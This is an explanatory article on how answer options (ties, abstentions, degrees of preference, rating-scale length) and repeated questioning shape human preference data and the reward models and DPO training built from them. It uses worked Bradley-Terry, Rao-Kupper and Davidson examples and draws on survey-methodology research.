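# How the number of answer options and repeated or varied questioning change human preference data

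## From a question about preferences to a reward model

Preference data record people's choices between things, such as two summaries of an article, two treatments, or two replies from a chatbot. Psychologists and statisticians have modelled such choices since the 1920s, and AI developers have used them to train systems since the late 2010s. The developers' main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output people prefer, and the developers adjust the system to produce more of what the second model scores highly. Comparisons are practical because most people find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write an ideal one.

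The choices depend on the question as well as on the person. Letting people answer "about equal", making them pick a side, and having them rank seven replies at once each produce different data. The same person may also answer differently next week. These differences reach the trained system through a few steps.

### One query, from the screen to the loss

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks by showing people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. With language models, people compared replies instead of clips. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps that have since become standard. OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on replies that people wrote, trained a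 reward model on people's comparisons of the model's own replies, then optimised the language model against the reward model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on replies from many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a current source. Suppose a person then sees both replies on a screen, with a question about them and a button under each reply. The replies are the items, the question about them is the query, the buttons are the answer options, and the person is the annotator. With only these two buttons, the query is a forced choice.

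When the annotator clicks on GPT-4's reply, a triple enters the training set, made up of the prompt, the preferred reply and the other reply. The triple does not record whether the annotator hesitated, knew the answer, found the advice about sources tiresome, or clicked at random.

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reply's score. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, swapping the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single value. To learn from clicks it needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write rA and rB for the two scores. Then

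P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of features the language model computes, fitting the rule amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' features.

The training loss for one click is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that click. A new reward model that scores both replies equally starts with a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training then raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's. The size of the loss gradient with respect to this score difference equals the probability that the model still gives to the other reply, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.1 once the model predicts the click with 90% confidence.

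### What a 60/40 split turns into

A right and a wrong answer to a factual question should produce lopsided data. Take instead two correct replies, one brisk and one warm, and suppose that 60 of 100 annotators choose A and 40 choose B. If p is the model's probability for A, each of the 60 clicks pulls the gap up with force 1 − p and each of the 40 pulls it down with force p. The forces balance when 60(1 − p) = 40p, which gives p = 0.6. Running the formula backwards,

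rA − rB = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The preference data determine only the difference between the scores. Scores of 0.41 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 10.41 and 10, so developers set the zero point by convention.

The implied gap also depends on how often people are assumed to make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random a constant 10% of the time, because people make some errors even when one clip is much better. This changes the predicted share for A from p to 0.05 + 0.9p. The same 60/40 split then implies a gap of about 0.45, and the model cannot predict a split more extreme than 95/5, however large the gap.

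Score gaps must add up across pairs, but people's choices may not follow that rule. If A beats B 60/40 and B beats a third reply C 60/40, the model must have a gap of 0.81 between A and C and predict that A wins 69% of the time. Annotators might instead prefer C to A, 60/40. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, and a model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three replies the same score and predicts 50/50 for every pair. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that Bradley-Terry training recovers the win probabilities encoded in comparison data if some set of scores can express them. Otherwise, it returns the nearest probabilities that scores can express, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The choice of which pairs to show annotators therefore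 affects which errors the reward model will make.

In the last step, the developers use the scores to change the language model. The standard objective rewards high-scoring replies and penalises drift from the starting model, with the weight of the penalty usually written β. At the exact optimum, the odds of producing A rather than B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/β). For the 60/40 pair, the multiplier is 1.5 when β = 1 and 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, when β = 0.1. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but modest distortions in the split still deserve attention because a weak penalty can turn a mild majority into near-exclusive behaviour.

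### The same likelihood without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that removes the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the optimum just described and solves it for the reward. A reply's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the optimised model's probability of producing that reply to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both replies answer the same prompt, so this term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference replaces rA − rB in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developers fit the language model directly to the clicks.

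For the brisk and the warm reply, DPO therefore trains the language model toward log-odds of A over B that have shifted by 0.41/β from their starting value. If a tie button or a tired annotator changes the 60/40 split, this target changes too.

The equivalence holds when the language model is flexible enough to express the true rewards, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) derives the same optimum for both methods under that condition. It can fail otherwise, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show with a small example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Three replies have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable parameter that can make the first reply more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first reply and the third, DPO learns that the first is good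 and makes it more likely, which makes the second reply, the best of the three, less likely. This happens even with unlimited data and annotators who make no errors beyond those that Bradley-Terry allows, because the model is too inflexible for the pairs chosen. Real language models have vastly more parameters, but still far fewer than there are possible prompts and replies, so the same failure could occur in them, though the example doesn't show how large it would be.

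### Two ways to have more than two options

"More than two options" can describe two different changes to the query, and they have different effects on the data.

One change is to offer more answers about the same pair. Annotators may be allowed to declare a tie, meaning that the items are about equal, or to abstain, meaning that they decline to choose. The answers may also distinguish degrees of preference, such as "A is slightly better" and "A is much better". Christiano and colleagues offered four answers about each pair of clips: the first, the second, equally good, or unable to compare. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the score gap towards zero, and left incomparable pairs out of the data. They made both choices for convenience, and other models give ties a separate probability.

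The other change adds items. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT team asked annotators to rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Ranking four replies yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, but these pairs are not independent, because they all come from one person reading one prompt in one sitting. When the team shuffled the pairs into a common pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together. Splitting a ranking into pairs lets researchers keep using the Bradley-Terry formula, while the Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a whole.

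The "number of options" in a preference dataset can mean either how many replies annotators compared or how many answers they could choose from when comparing them. For example, annotators might rank nine replies with no ties allowed, or compare two replies using seven degrees of preference.

### Three ways to ask again

A researcher can repeat a question by showing the same person the same query later, with nothing on the screen changed. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM annotator who saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and the model's offer of help, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When people must instead choose between two replies, the corresponding measure is the flip rate, the share of repeated queries on which a person changes their answer.

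A researcher can also ask about the same items and issue in another form, by swapping the left and right replies or by asking which is worse instead of which is better. A changed answer may come from the new form or from the ordinary inconsistency that an exact repeat would also have shown, so researchers need a baseline of exact repeats to see the effect of form.

The loosest kind of repetition asks a similar question in a different setting. For example, a person might compare two replies about the president of Kenya in a different task and on a phone. Consistent answers suggest a general attitude, such as liking replies that include their limitations. A different answer is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the person may have noticed a difference between the items that matters.

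### Reliable answers that miss the point

Reliability is how consistently a person gives the same answer under the same conditions. Validity is how well the answer reflects what the researchers set out to measure. Repeating a question exactly tests reliability but cannot establish validity.

Suppose a user writes that she has lost her job and cannot sleep. Reply A sets out the rules and deadlines for unemployment benefit. Reply B acknowledges the bad week and suggests one manageable thing to do in the morning. Annotators are asked which reply is more helpful, and the developers mean helpful to this user, who needed steadying. One annotator reads "helpful" as "informative", so she picks A today, next month, and when the replies swap sides. Her answers are perfectly reliable but measure the wrong thing, a point Ghafouri and colleagues make using the same substitution. Her consistency even makes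 the problem worse for the reward model. If every annotator read the word as she does, no votes for B would limit the gap between the two replies' scores, and the model would assign an ever higher probability to A being the better reply.

Agreement between annotators does not show that their judgments are correct, since two annotators who misread a prompt in the same way will agree with each other. The InstructGPT annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, but they were judging prompts that other people had written, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that they could have misjudged what the user intended. Very different data could also produce the same agreement rate. Annotators could have split about 84/16 on every pair of responses, or been unanimous on 45% of pairs and chosen at random on the rest.

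Validity still requires reliability, because answers that vary at random cannot track anything closely. But reliable answers are not necessarily valid, which is easy to overlook.

### What a single forced choice takes for granted

Anyone who treats one click as a preference assumes that the annotator preferred one of the two replies, that this preference lasts beyond that moment, and that the question recorded it without changing it. Ghafouri and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for many comparisons, particularly when one reply is clearly better. They expect problems with value-laden or unfamiliar material, where people may have no opinion or may form one from whatever the question brings to mind.

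The Bradley-Terry model does not, however, require people to always give the same answer. An annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a score gap of ln 3, about 1.1, describes it well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation when answers vary because people weigh real considerations differently on different days. They argue that it fails when there is no preference behind the variation, or when the variation follows the wording or the order of presentation. The stability assumption can therefore be weakened from a fixed answer to a fixed probability of each answer, but the other two assumptions are still needed.

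None of the three can be checked from single clicks. The 60/40 split could come from 100 people who each lean slightly towards A and would choose it six times in ten, or from 60 people who would always choose A and 40 who would always choose B. It could also come from 20 people who firmly prefer A and 80 who have no preference but divide evenly because the screen offers no other option. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish such populations, however many clicks a developer collects. The reward model assigns a gap of 0.41 in every case, although the second population might want two differently tuned systems and most of the third wanted an option to say they had no preference.

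## Ties and abstentions as answers

Suppose 100 annotators compare a brisk reply, A, with a warm reply, B. Thirty prefer A, ten prefer B, and sixty see no difference. In a forced choice, those sixty must still choose one, and the score gap the reward model learns depends on how they choose.

### How people fill in an answer

If the sixty click at random, about thirty choose each reply, so A gets about 60 votes and B about 40, for a gap of about 0.41. If they click whatever is on the left, A gets 90 votes when it appears there and 30 when it appears on the right. If they follow a habit such as picking the longer reply, and A is longer, A gets 90 votes in either position, for a gap of ln 9, about 2.20.

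Repeated queries can separate these cases. The table assumes that the forty people with a preference never change their answer.

| How the sixty choose | Votes for A on the left | Votes for A on the right | People who switch replies on an exact repeat | People who switch when the sides swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Always the left reply | 90 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Always the longer reply | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

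Randomising which side each reply appears on brings the left-clickers' votes back to 60/40 on average, so the reward model learns the same gap as it would from random clicks. Randomising does not correct for the habit of picking the longer reply. A reward model trained on those votes learns to give length a lot of weight, and does so on every new prompt. Repeating the forced choice cannot distinguish sixty people who like longer replies from sixty who have no view and pick the longer one to get past the question.

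Survey respondents sometimes give opinions on issues they know little about. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, Schuman and Presser (1981) asked Americans about an obscure bill, the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. Roughly 30% gave an opinion when the question did not mention "don't know", and roughly 10% did when it was offered. Their opinions were not random, because people seemed to guess from the name what the law might do and then answer in line with broader attitudes such as their trust in government. Annotators who do the same with an unfamiliar prompt will not split 50/50, so the assumption that they do is based more on convenience than on evidence.

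### Two models with room for a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties long before chatbots, and the two best-known extensions start from different ideas. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind both.

Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that a judge's senses may be too blunt to register a small difference. They added a threshold, α, below which the judge declares a tie. Writing d for the score gap rA − rB,

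P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(α − d))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(α + d))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

When the threshold α is zero, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. In the example, P(A) = 0.3 requires d − α = ln(0.3/0.7), about −0.847, and P(B) = 0.1 requires −d − α = ln(0.1/0.9), about −2.197. Solving the two equations gives α ≈ 1.52 and d ≈ 0.675.

Davidson (1970) wanted the odds of A against B among people who do choose to equal the ratio of the items' strengths, which the Rao-Kupper model does not guarantee. Strength here means the exponential of the score, so sA = exp(rA). He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the strengths, √(sA·sB), with a parameter ν that sets how common ties are:

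P(A) = sA / (sA + sB + 2ν√(sA·sB))

P(tie) = 2ν√(sA·sB) / (sA + sB + 2ν√(sA·sB))

Strengths of 3 and 1 with ν = √3 fit the example exactly. The tie term is 2 × √3 × √3 = 6 and the total is 10, so the shares are 3/10, 1/10 and 6/10. The gap between the log strengths is ln 3, about 1.10.

The same hundred people therefore give three different gaps. Each gap implies a different forecast of what would happen if the tie button were removed, and each affects the language model differently under the standard objective with β = 0.1.

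| Treatment of the sixty | Score gap | Forecast for a forced choice | Factor by which the odds of A over B grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair guessing | 0.41 | 60/40 | 58 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.675 | 66/34 | about 850 |
| Davidson | 1.10 | 75/25 | about 59,000 |

Under fair guessing, the sixty people who answered "tie" have no preference, and their votes pull the gap towards zero. Under Rao-Kupper, they have faint impressions that favour A slightly more often than B, and a forced choice would reveal them. Under Davidson, they would divide three to one, like the people who already chose, so the gap for this pair is the same as if a developer had discarded the ties. Davidson and discarding ties give different gaps once many pairs share one value of ν, because Davidson then gives a smaller gap to a pair with more ties than ν predicts.

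Votes on one pair of replies can't show which model is right, because Rao-Kupper and Davidson each have two adjustable numbers and can match any three shares in which both replies get some votes. A direct test would give the tie button to a random half of the annotators. Schuman and Presser ran many similar experiments on opinion questions, adding a middle answer to one version. The middle answer typically gained 10 to 20 percentage points, and the ratio between the two sides usually changed little. This pattern is closer to 75/25 than to 60/40. The result may not carry over to annotators, because people surveyed about an issue such as divorce law have often encountered it before, whereas an annotator has known the two replies for perhaps a minute.

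### What the missing button costs, in theory and simulation

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated the error that a forced choice introduces if people really follow the Rao-Kupper model and guess fairly when they see a tie. With θ = exp(α) and a true gap d, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on unlimited data learns

d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ·exp(−d))]

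The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned gap is too small. In the example, the gap shrinks by 40%, from 0.675 to 0.405, which is the gap for a 60/40 split. A true gap of 5 shrinks by 17%, to 4.14. The reduction is at most ln((1 + θ²)/2θ), or about 0.88 here. Because small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, developers can't correct them by rescaling every score or choosing a different β.

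The experiments in the same paper are weaker evidence than the theorem. In a simulation with known rewards, modelling ties brought the learned gaps only 0.02 to 0.04 closer to the true ones on average. Liu, Ge and Zhu then applied a correction to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. With θ set to 5, the share of test pairs that a tiny language model ranked correctly rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. This gain is puzzling because accuracy depends only on the sign of a gap, which the bias never reverses. The correction probably helped more by requiring a wider margin for each win during training than by removing the bias.

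HH-RLHF contains no ties, so a further experiment used two language models to judge whether the two responses in each pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. These were too few to affect training, so the researchers built smaller datasets with higher shares of ties. The model trained with the tie-aware loss beat the one trained with ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties rose. Llama and Qwen models supplied both the tie labels and the verdicts on which model won, and the paper lists the lack of human-labeled ties as its main limitation.

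Chen and colleagues put the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas into DPO. For translation, a language model produced 32 versions of each sentence and an automatic quality measure scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, the tie was the pair with the smallest score gap under an earlier DPO model. Ordinary DPO, which had to treat one member of each tied pair as the winner, did worse with these pairs than without them. The tie-aware versions performed about as well as DPO on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the starting model. This fits the formula, in which a score gap of zero leaves the starting model's odds between two answers unchanged. In one summary test with ties included, ordinary DPO beat human-written summaries 58.6% of the time according to an automatic judge, compared with 68.0%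 for Rao-Kupper and 68.8% for Davidson.

On new translation pairs, a model trained with DPO on only the clear pairs gave most tied pairs a probability near 0 or 1, as if one translation were plainly better. When Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper rule to sort pairs into wins and ties, this model identified 33% of the ties, while one trained with the Rao-Kupper loss identified 72%. However, the second model's accuracy on the clear pairs was lower, at 75% compared with 87%.

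*TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization; Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also used the Rao-Kupper formula. Its training sets each had 20,000 pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties, meaning that GPT-4 had given both replies the same quality score. Mistral-7B's average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning was 71.2 with TODO and 70.8 with DPO when 20% of the pairs were ties, and 71.0 with TODO and 66.2 with DPO when none were. TODO's largest advantage therefore came from data with no recorded ties, so the threshold must help in some way other than accounting for ties. As in the HH-RLHF experiment, it may help by requiring a wider margin for each win.

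All three projects also fixed the threshold in advance instead of estimating it from tie rates. In the 30/10/60 example, this matters as much as the choice of formula. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good items tie half the time, which lowers the best-fitting gap from 0.675 to 0.50 for Rao-Kupper and from 1.10 to 0.81 for Davidson. The main TODO experiments used α = 0.5, which makes equal replies tie only 24% of the time. The best-fitting gap is then 0.33, smaller than the gap from a forced choice with fair guessing. When the threshold is too low for the observed tie rate, the model can fit the extra ties only by moving the scores closer together. A threshold of 0.5 may have suited the TODO training sets, where ties were rarer, but developers cannot assume that it suits human data.

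### Ties that people gave

Language models are poor substitutes for people in studying ties, because how often they declare one depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged pairs of replies that people had already voted on and declared ties for only 4.25% of single-turn queries, even counting cases where both replies were poor. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people comparing two arguments chose "tie" less often than they chose either argument, while Mistral-7B, prompted to reason first, declared ties in up to 92% of comparisons.

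Guo and colleagues ran one test on human votes, using data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote on the replies. When 17% of the training votes were ties, TODO predicted held-out votes with 78.5% accuracy and DPO with 76.3%. Without ties, DPO was slightly ahead, 77.5% to 76.8%. Including ties thus improved the accuracy of TODO, which can represent them, and lowered that of DPO, which cannot, as the theory predicts. The margins are small, though, and TODO's 78.5% came from a threshold of 0.1. At 0.8, its accuracy fell to 76.4%, level with DPO, and at 1.2 training broke down.

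Since then, reward models for generated video have been trained on human ties. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) used the Rao-Kupper loss. It reports that plain Bradley-Terry gave many tied pairs sizeable score gaps, whereas the tie-aware model kept the gaps near zero and still separated the clear wins. This is partly expected, because the loss pushes the scores of tied pairs together. The result shows that a reward model can learn to tell ties from clear wins, but not that people prefer the resulting videos. *Reward Lightning* (2026) adopted the same loss with θ = 5.

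How ties are handled doesn't always matter. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in small puzzle environments, using preferences supplied by a program instead of people. Leaving out exact ties instead of counting them as half a vote for each side made little difference, and the difference didn't consistently favor either method. This is weak evidence about human ties, because the program declared a tie only when two errors were identical, while a person may declare one without reading both replies.

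Public comparison sites have the most human ties, and these ties raise a problem for the threshold idea. Chatbot Arena at first counted a tie as a simultaneous win and loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) fitted 30 versions of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to the site's votes, including a version that counted ties this way. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether ties should affect the ratings. In three datasets from the site, covering text, search and images, 30% to 40% of votes were ties. Under four rating systems, they predicted each vote before using it to update the ratings. Skipping the updates for ties improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the system, even though the predictions were still tested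 on ties. Skipping the same number of votes at random did not help.

Ties were linked more to the prompt than to the models. Prompts that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy were 1.37 times as likely to end in a tie, and the most objective ones were 1.35 times as likely. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, though ties were slightly less common among the most mismatched models.

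This undermines the use of a tie as evidence that two chatbots are equally capable. It doesn't refute a reward model based on Rao-Kupper, because a reward model scores replies. If a strong and a weak model both answer that Paris is the capital of France, their replies are equally good and a score gap of zero is correct, but that doesn't mean the models are equally capable. A single threshold α for all prompts is harder to defend. If people tie more readily on easy factual questions than on creative ones, α should vary with the prompt, as the tie parameter in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) does.

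### "About equal", "both bad" and "cannot tell"

Annotators may choose a tie for reasons other than seeing no difference between the replies. Suppose both replies name Jacob Zuma as the current president of South Africa. One annotator may choose a tie because the replies are equally wrong, and another because they don't know who the president is. If a developer counts every tie as half a vote for each reply, training pushes the score gap towards zero in every case, although only the annotators who compared the replies gave a reason for doing so.

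In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed people two robot trajectories and let them answer that the two were about equal. Their model of this answer includes the smallest difference a person can perceive and uses the same formula as Rao and Kupper's. They also chose queries that the robot would learn from but that a person could answer easily, which reduces the number of "about equal" clicks that mean only "this is too hard". Christiano and colleagues offered a separate "unable to compare" answer for such cases.

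Chatbot Arena splits its ties in another way, with separate buttons for "tie" and "both bad". *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* uses this difference by adding an imaginary bad model with a score fixed at zero, so that "both bad" becomes more probable when both real models score low. The zero point is arbitrary in ordinary comparisons, but here the "both bad" votes determine it. A low score therefore means that people found the replies poor, not merely worse than the alternatives.

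Pooling the two kinds of tie may also harm training. *SoliReward* (2025), a reward model for generated video, separates "win-ties" from "lose-ties" (judging by the names, pairs of good videos and pairs of failed ones). It trains on the win-ties and warns that treating wrongly paired videos as ties makes the reward model worse at distinguishing quality. One plausible reason is that two videos can fail in different ways, so an annotator who rejects both has not necessarily judged them equal. Forcing their scores together would erase any difference in how bad they are.

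"Cannot tell" is the hardest answer to use because it carries no direct information about the gap. If all sixty people in the example gave it, the natural choice would be to drop them and fit the other forty, which gives a gap of ln 3. This is reasonable if the sixty differ from the forty only in lacking the knowledge. But if they abstained because checking the replies takes expertise, the reward model learns from people who had that expertise or thought they did. Across a whole dataset, dropping these answers also removes the hardest prompts, so the reward model gets the least training where its scores are hardest to check.

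### Empty answers and avoided effort

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer people a "no opinion" option. The case for offering one rests on experiments like the one with the Agricultural Trade Act. Across a range of questions, Schuman and Presser found that explicitly asking whether people had an opinion often raised the share who said they had none by about 20 percentage points. Many of these people would otherwise have made up an answer on the spot that an analyst could not have told apart from a considered one.

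In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) used nine experiments in three household surveys to argue that a "no opinion" option encourages people to skip the work of forming or retrieving an opinion they could have given. People with less education chose the option more often, as did those who put little effort into the survey. It was also chosen more often late in the questionnaire and when people answered in private instead of aloud. Lack of knowledge could explain the effect of education, but not why people chose the option more often later in the same questionnaire.

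They also tested the main argument for a "don't know" option, which is that it removes mostly empty answers. If it does, the remaining answers should be more consistent over time and respond more sensibly to changes in the question. They found neither improvement. This is the strongest evidence against assuming that a "don't know" option improves the data, though it concerns political and social attitudes measured in interviews.

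Both accounts can be true of different people in the same survey. Annotators paid per comparison also have a financial reason to choose "tie", since they earn more per hour by clicking it after reading half of each reply. A high tie rate among the sixty could therefore reflect equal replies or tired annotators. If fatigue were the main cause, ties should become more common towards the end of a session, whatever the prompt, whereas if the replies were the cause, different people should mark the same pairs as ties. The Chatbot Arena results suggest that the replies are part of the cause, since easy and objective prompts produced more ties. But visitors to that site are unpaid and can leave when they are bored, so they have less reason to rush than a paid annotator with two hundred comparisons left.

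## Degrees of preference and rating scales

A forced choice between responses A and B records the same answer whether the annotator found A slightly clearer or found B useless. Letting people answer "slightly better" or "much better" separates the two cases. Without such answers, a Bradley-Terry model can estimate the size of a score gap only from how many people disagree, which takes many votes.

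Developers can also show one reply at a time and ask people to rate it from 1 to 5, 1 to 7 or 0 to 100. Subtracting one reply's rating from another's shows which is preferred and by how much. Graded comparisons and ratings both provide more information per answer than a forced choice, provided that "much better" or "4" means about the same thing each time somebody uses it.

### From "much better" to a number in the loss

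Let d be the score gap between the reply an annotator preferred and the other one. Let m be the strength of the preference, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let σ(x) stand for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, −ln σ(d), ignores m. Developers can bring strength in as a margin or a weight, or they can fit ratings directly:

Margin: −ln σ(d − m)

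Weight: −m · ln σ(d)

Regression: (r − y)²

In the regression loss, r is a single reply's score and y is the rating an annotator gave it.

Suppose an annotator called A much better and the score gap has already reached 2. The gradient widening the gap is 0.12 under the ordinary loss, 0.36 under the weighted loss and 0.73 under the margin loss. The weighted loss counts one "much better" as three ordinary preferences. The margin loss has the same formula as a win in the Rao-Kupper model, with m in place of the tie threshold α, so its gradient stays large until the winner is well ahead. Regression trains the scores to match the ratings themselves, which gives the scores a zero point that comparisons can't supply.

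The choice of loss matters most when people disagree. Suppose 60 annotators call A slightly better and 40 prefer B, either slightly or by a lot. The table gives the gap rA − rB that a model would learn from all 100 answers under each loss. For the last row, the regression target is the gap itself, coded +1 for "A is slightly better", −1 for "B is slightly better" and −3 for "B is much better".

| Loss | The 40 say B is slightly better | The 40 say B is much better |
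|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Weight | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| Regression | 0.20 | −0.60 |

When strength of preference is used as a weight or a regression target, forty people who strongly prefer B outweigh sixty who slightly prefer A. The margin loss keeps A ahead because the push from one click can never exceed 1, however large m is. A developer who picks one of these losses is also deciding how much a minority with strong preferences should count, probably without meaning to.

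### A comparison of the losses on human answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried all of these losses on one set of prompts and replies. Three to five annotators per task first rated two replies on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose one of six degrees of preference, coded from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), or a seventh option if neither reply was valid. The team left out a tie option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences.

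Wang and colleagues got one label per task by keeping the three most similar answers, averaging them and rounding the result. They discarded the 10% of tasks where even these three answers spanned more than two points. They also excluded the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, reasoning that such a weak preference would add noise.

This second exclusion removes every pair on which the three retained annotators disagreed about the winner. The scale has no zero, so three answers within two points of each other can favour different replies only if all of them are "slightly better", as in −1, −1 and 1, and the average of every such trio rounds to zero. The training set therefore lacks these mild preferences, for which an ordinary fit to a two-to-one vote would have learned a gap of ln 2, about 0.69. Some real splits also became unanimous, because answers of 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1 reduce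 to three votes for the second reply.

Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878 over these steps, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements more weight (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of that rise is automatic, because keeping the most similar answers and discarding the disputed pairs would raise agreement even if the dissenters were right.

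The team then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model picks the better of two replies. The ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, the weighted loss 92.7, and regression on the helpfulness ratings 93.0. Training the regression model further with the weighted loss gave 93.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the training uses the strength of preference. Sampling error on a benchmark of this size is roughly half a point per model, so the 1.2-point gap between the weighted and ordinary losses is suggestive, but the 0.3-point gap between the weighted loss and regression is too small to interpret. When the team used the same three comparison losses in DPO, the resulting language models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, an automated test of helpfulness,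 with error margins of two to three points, so any benefit from using preference strength was too small to detect.

The dataset also shows the limits of a five-point scale. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, the combined preference still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time.

### How many points are enough

A finer scale would break some of those ties, but the benefit shrinks quickly as options are added. If people's impressions are spread evenly over a range and they report them in k equal categories, rounding discards 1/k² of the variance. That is 25% with two categories, 11% with three, 4% with five and 2% with seven. Moving from seven points to a hundred can therefore recover only about 2% of the variance, and only if people can distinguish adjacent ratings such as 63 and 64.

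Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of service on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. For some of these scales, the table shows the correlation between the two occasions and a t statistic for how sharply the scale separated the most satisfied third of respondents from the least satisfied third.

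| Points on the scale | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest correlation | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination (t) | 19.2 | 16.8 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 23.4 |

Test-retest reliability rose until about seven points, stayed level to ten and then fell slightly. The two-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with six to ten points, and the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with eight or nine. The evidence on discrimination is weaker, because only the three-point scale differed significantly from any other, doing worse than the 9- and 101-point scales. All eleven versions came in one questionnaire, so people could base their answer on one scale on their answer to the last, which would make the scales look more alike than they are.

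Later work mostly supports the same range. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, recommend four to seven categories and warn that offering more than people can tell apart may add error. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes an analysis of health questionnaires that favoured four to six categories, because with more than six the analysts usually had to merge some to make their model fit. The results in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* fit less neatly, with corrected reliability of 0.64 to 0.67 for four points and 0.72 to 0.82 for eleven. The only length tested in between was six, so reliability could have stopped improving at seven.

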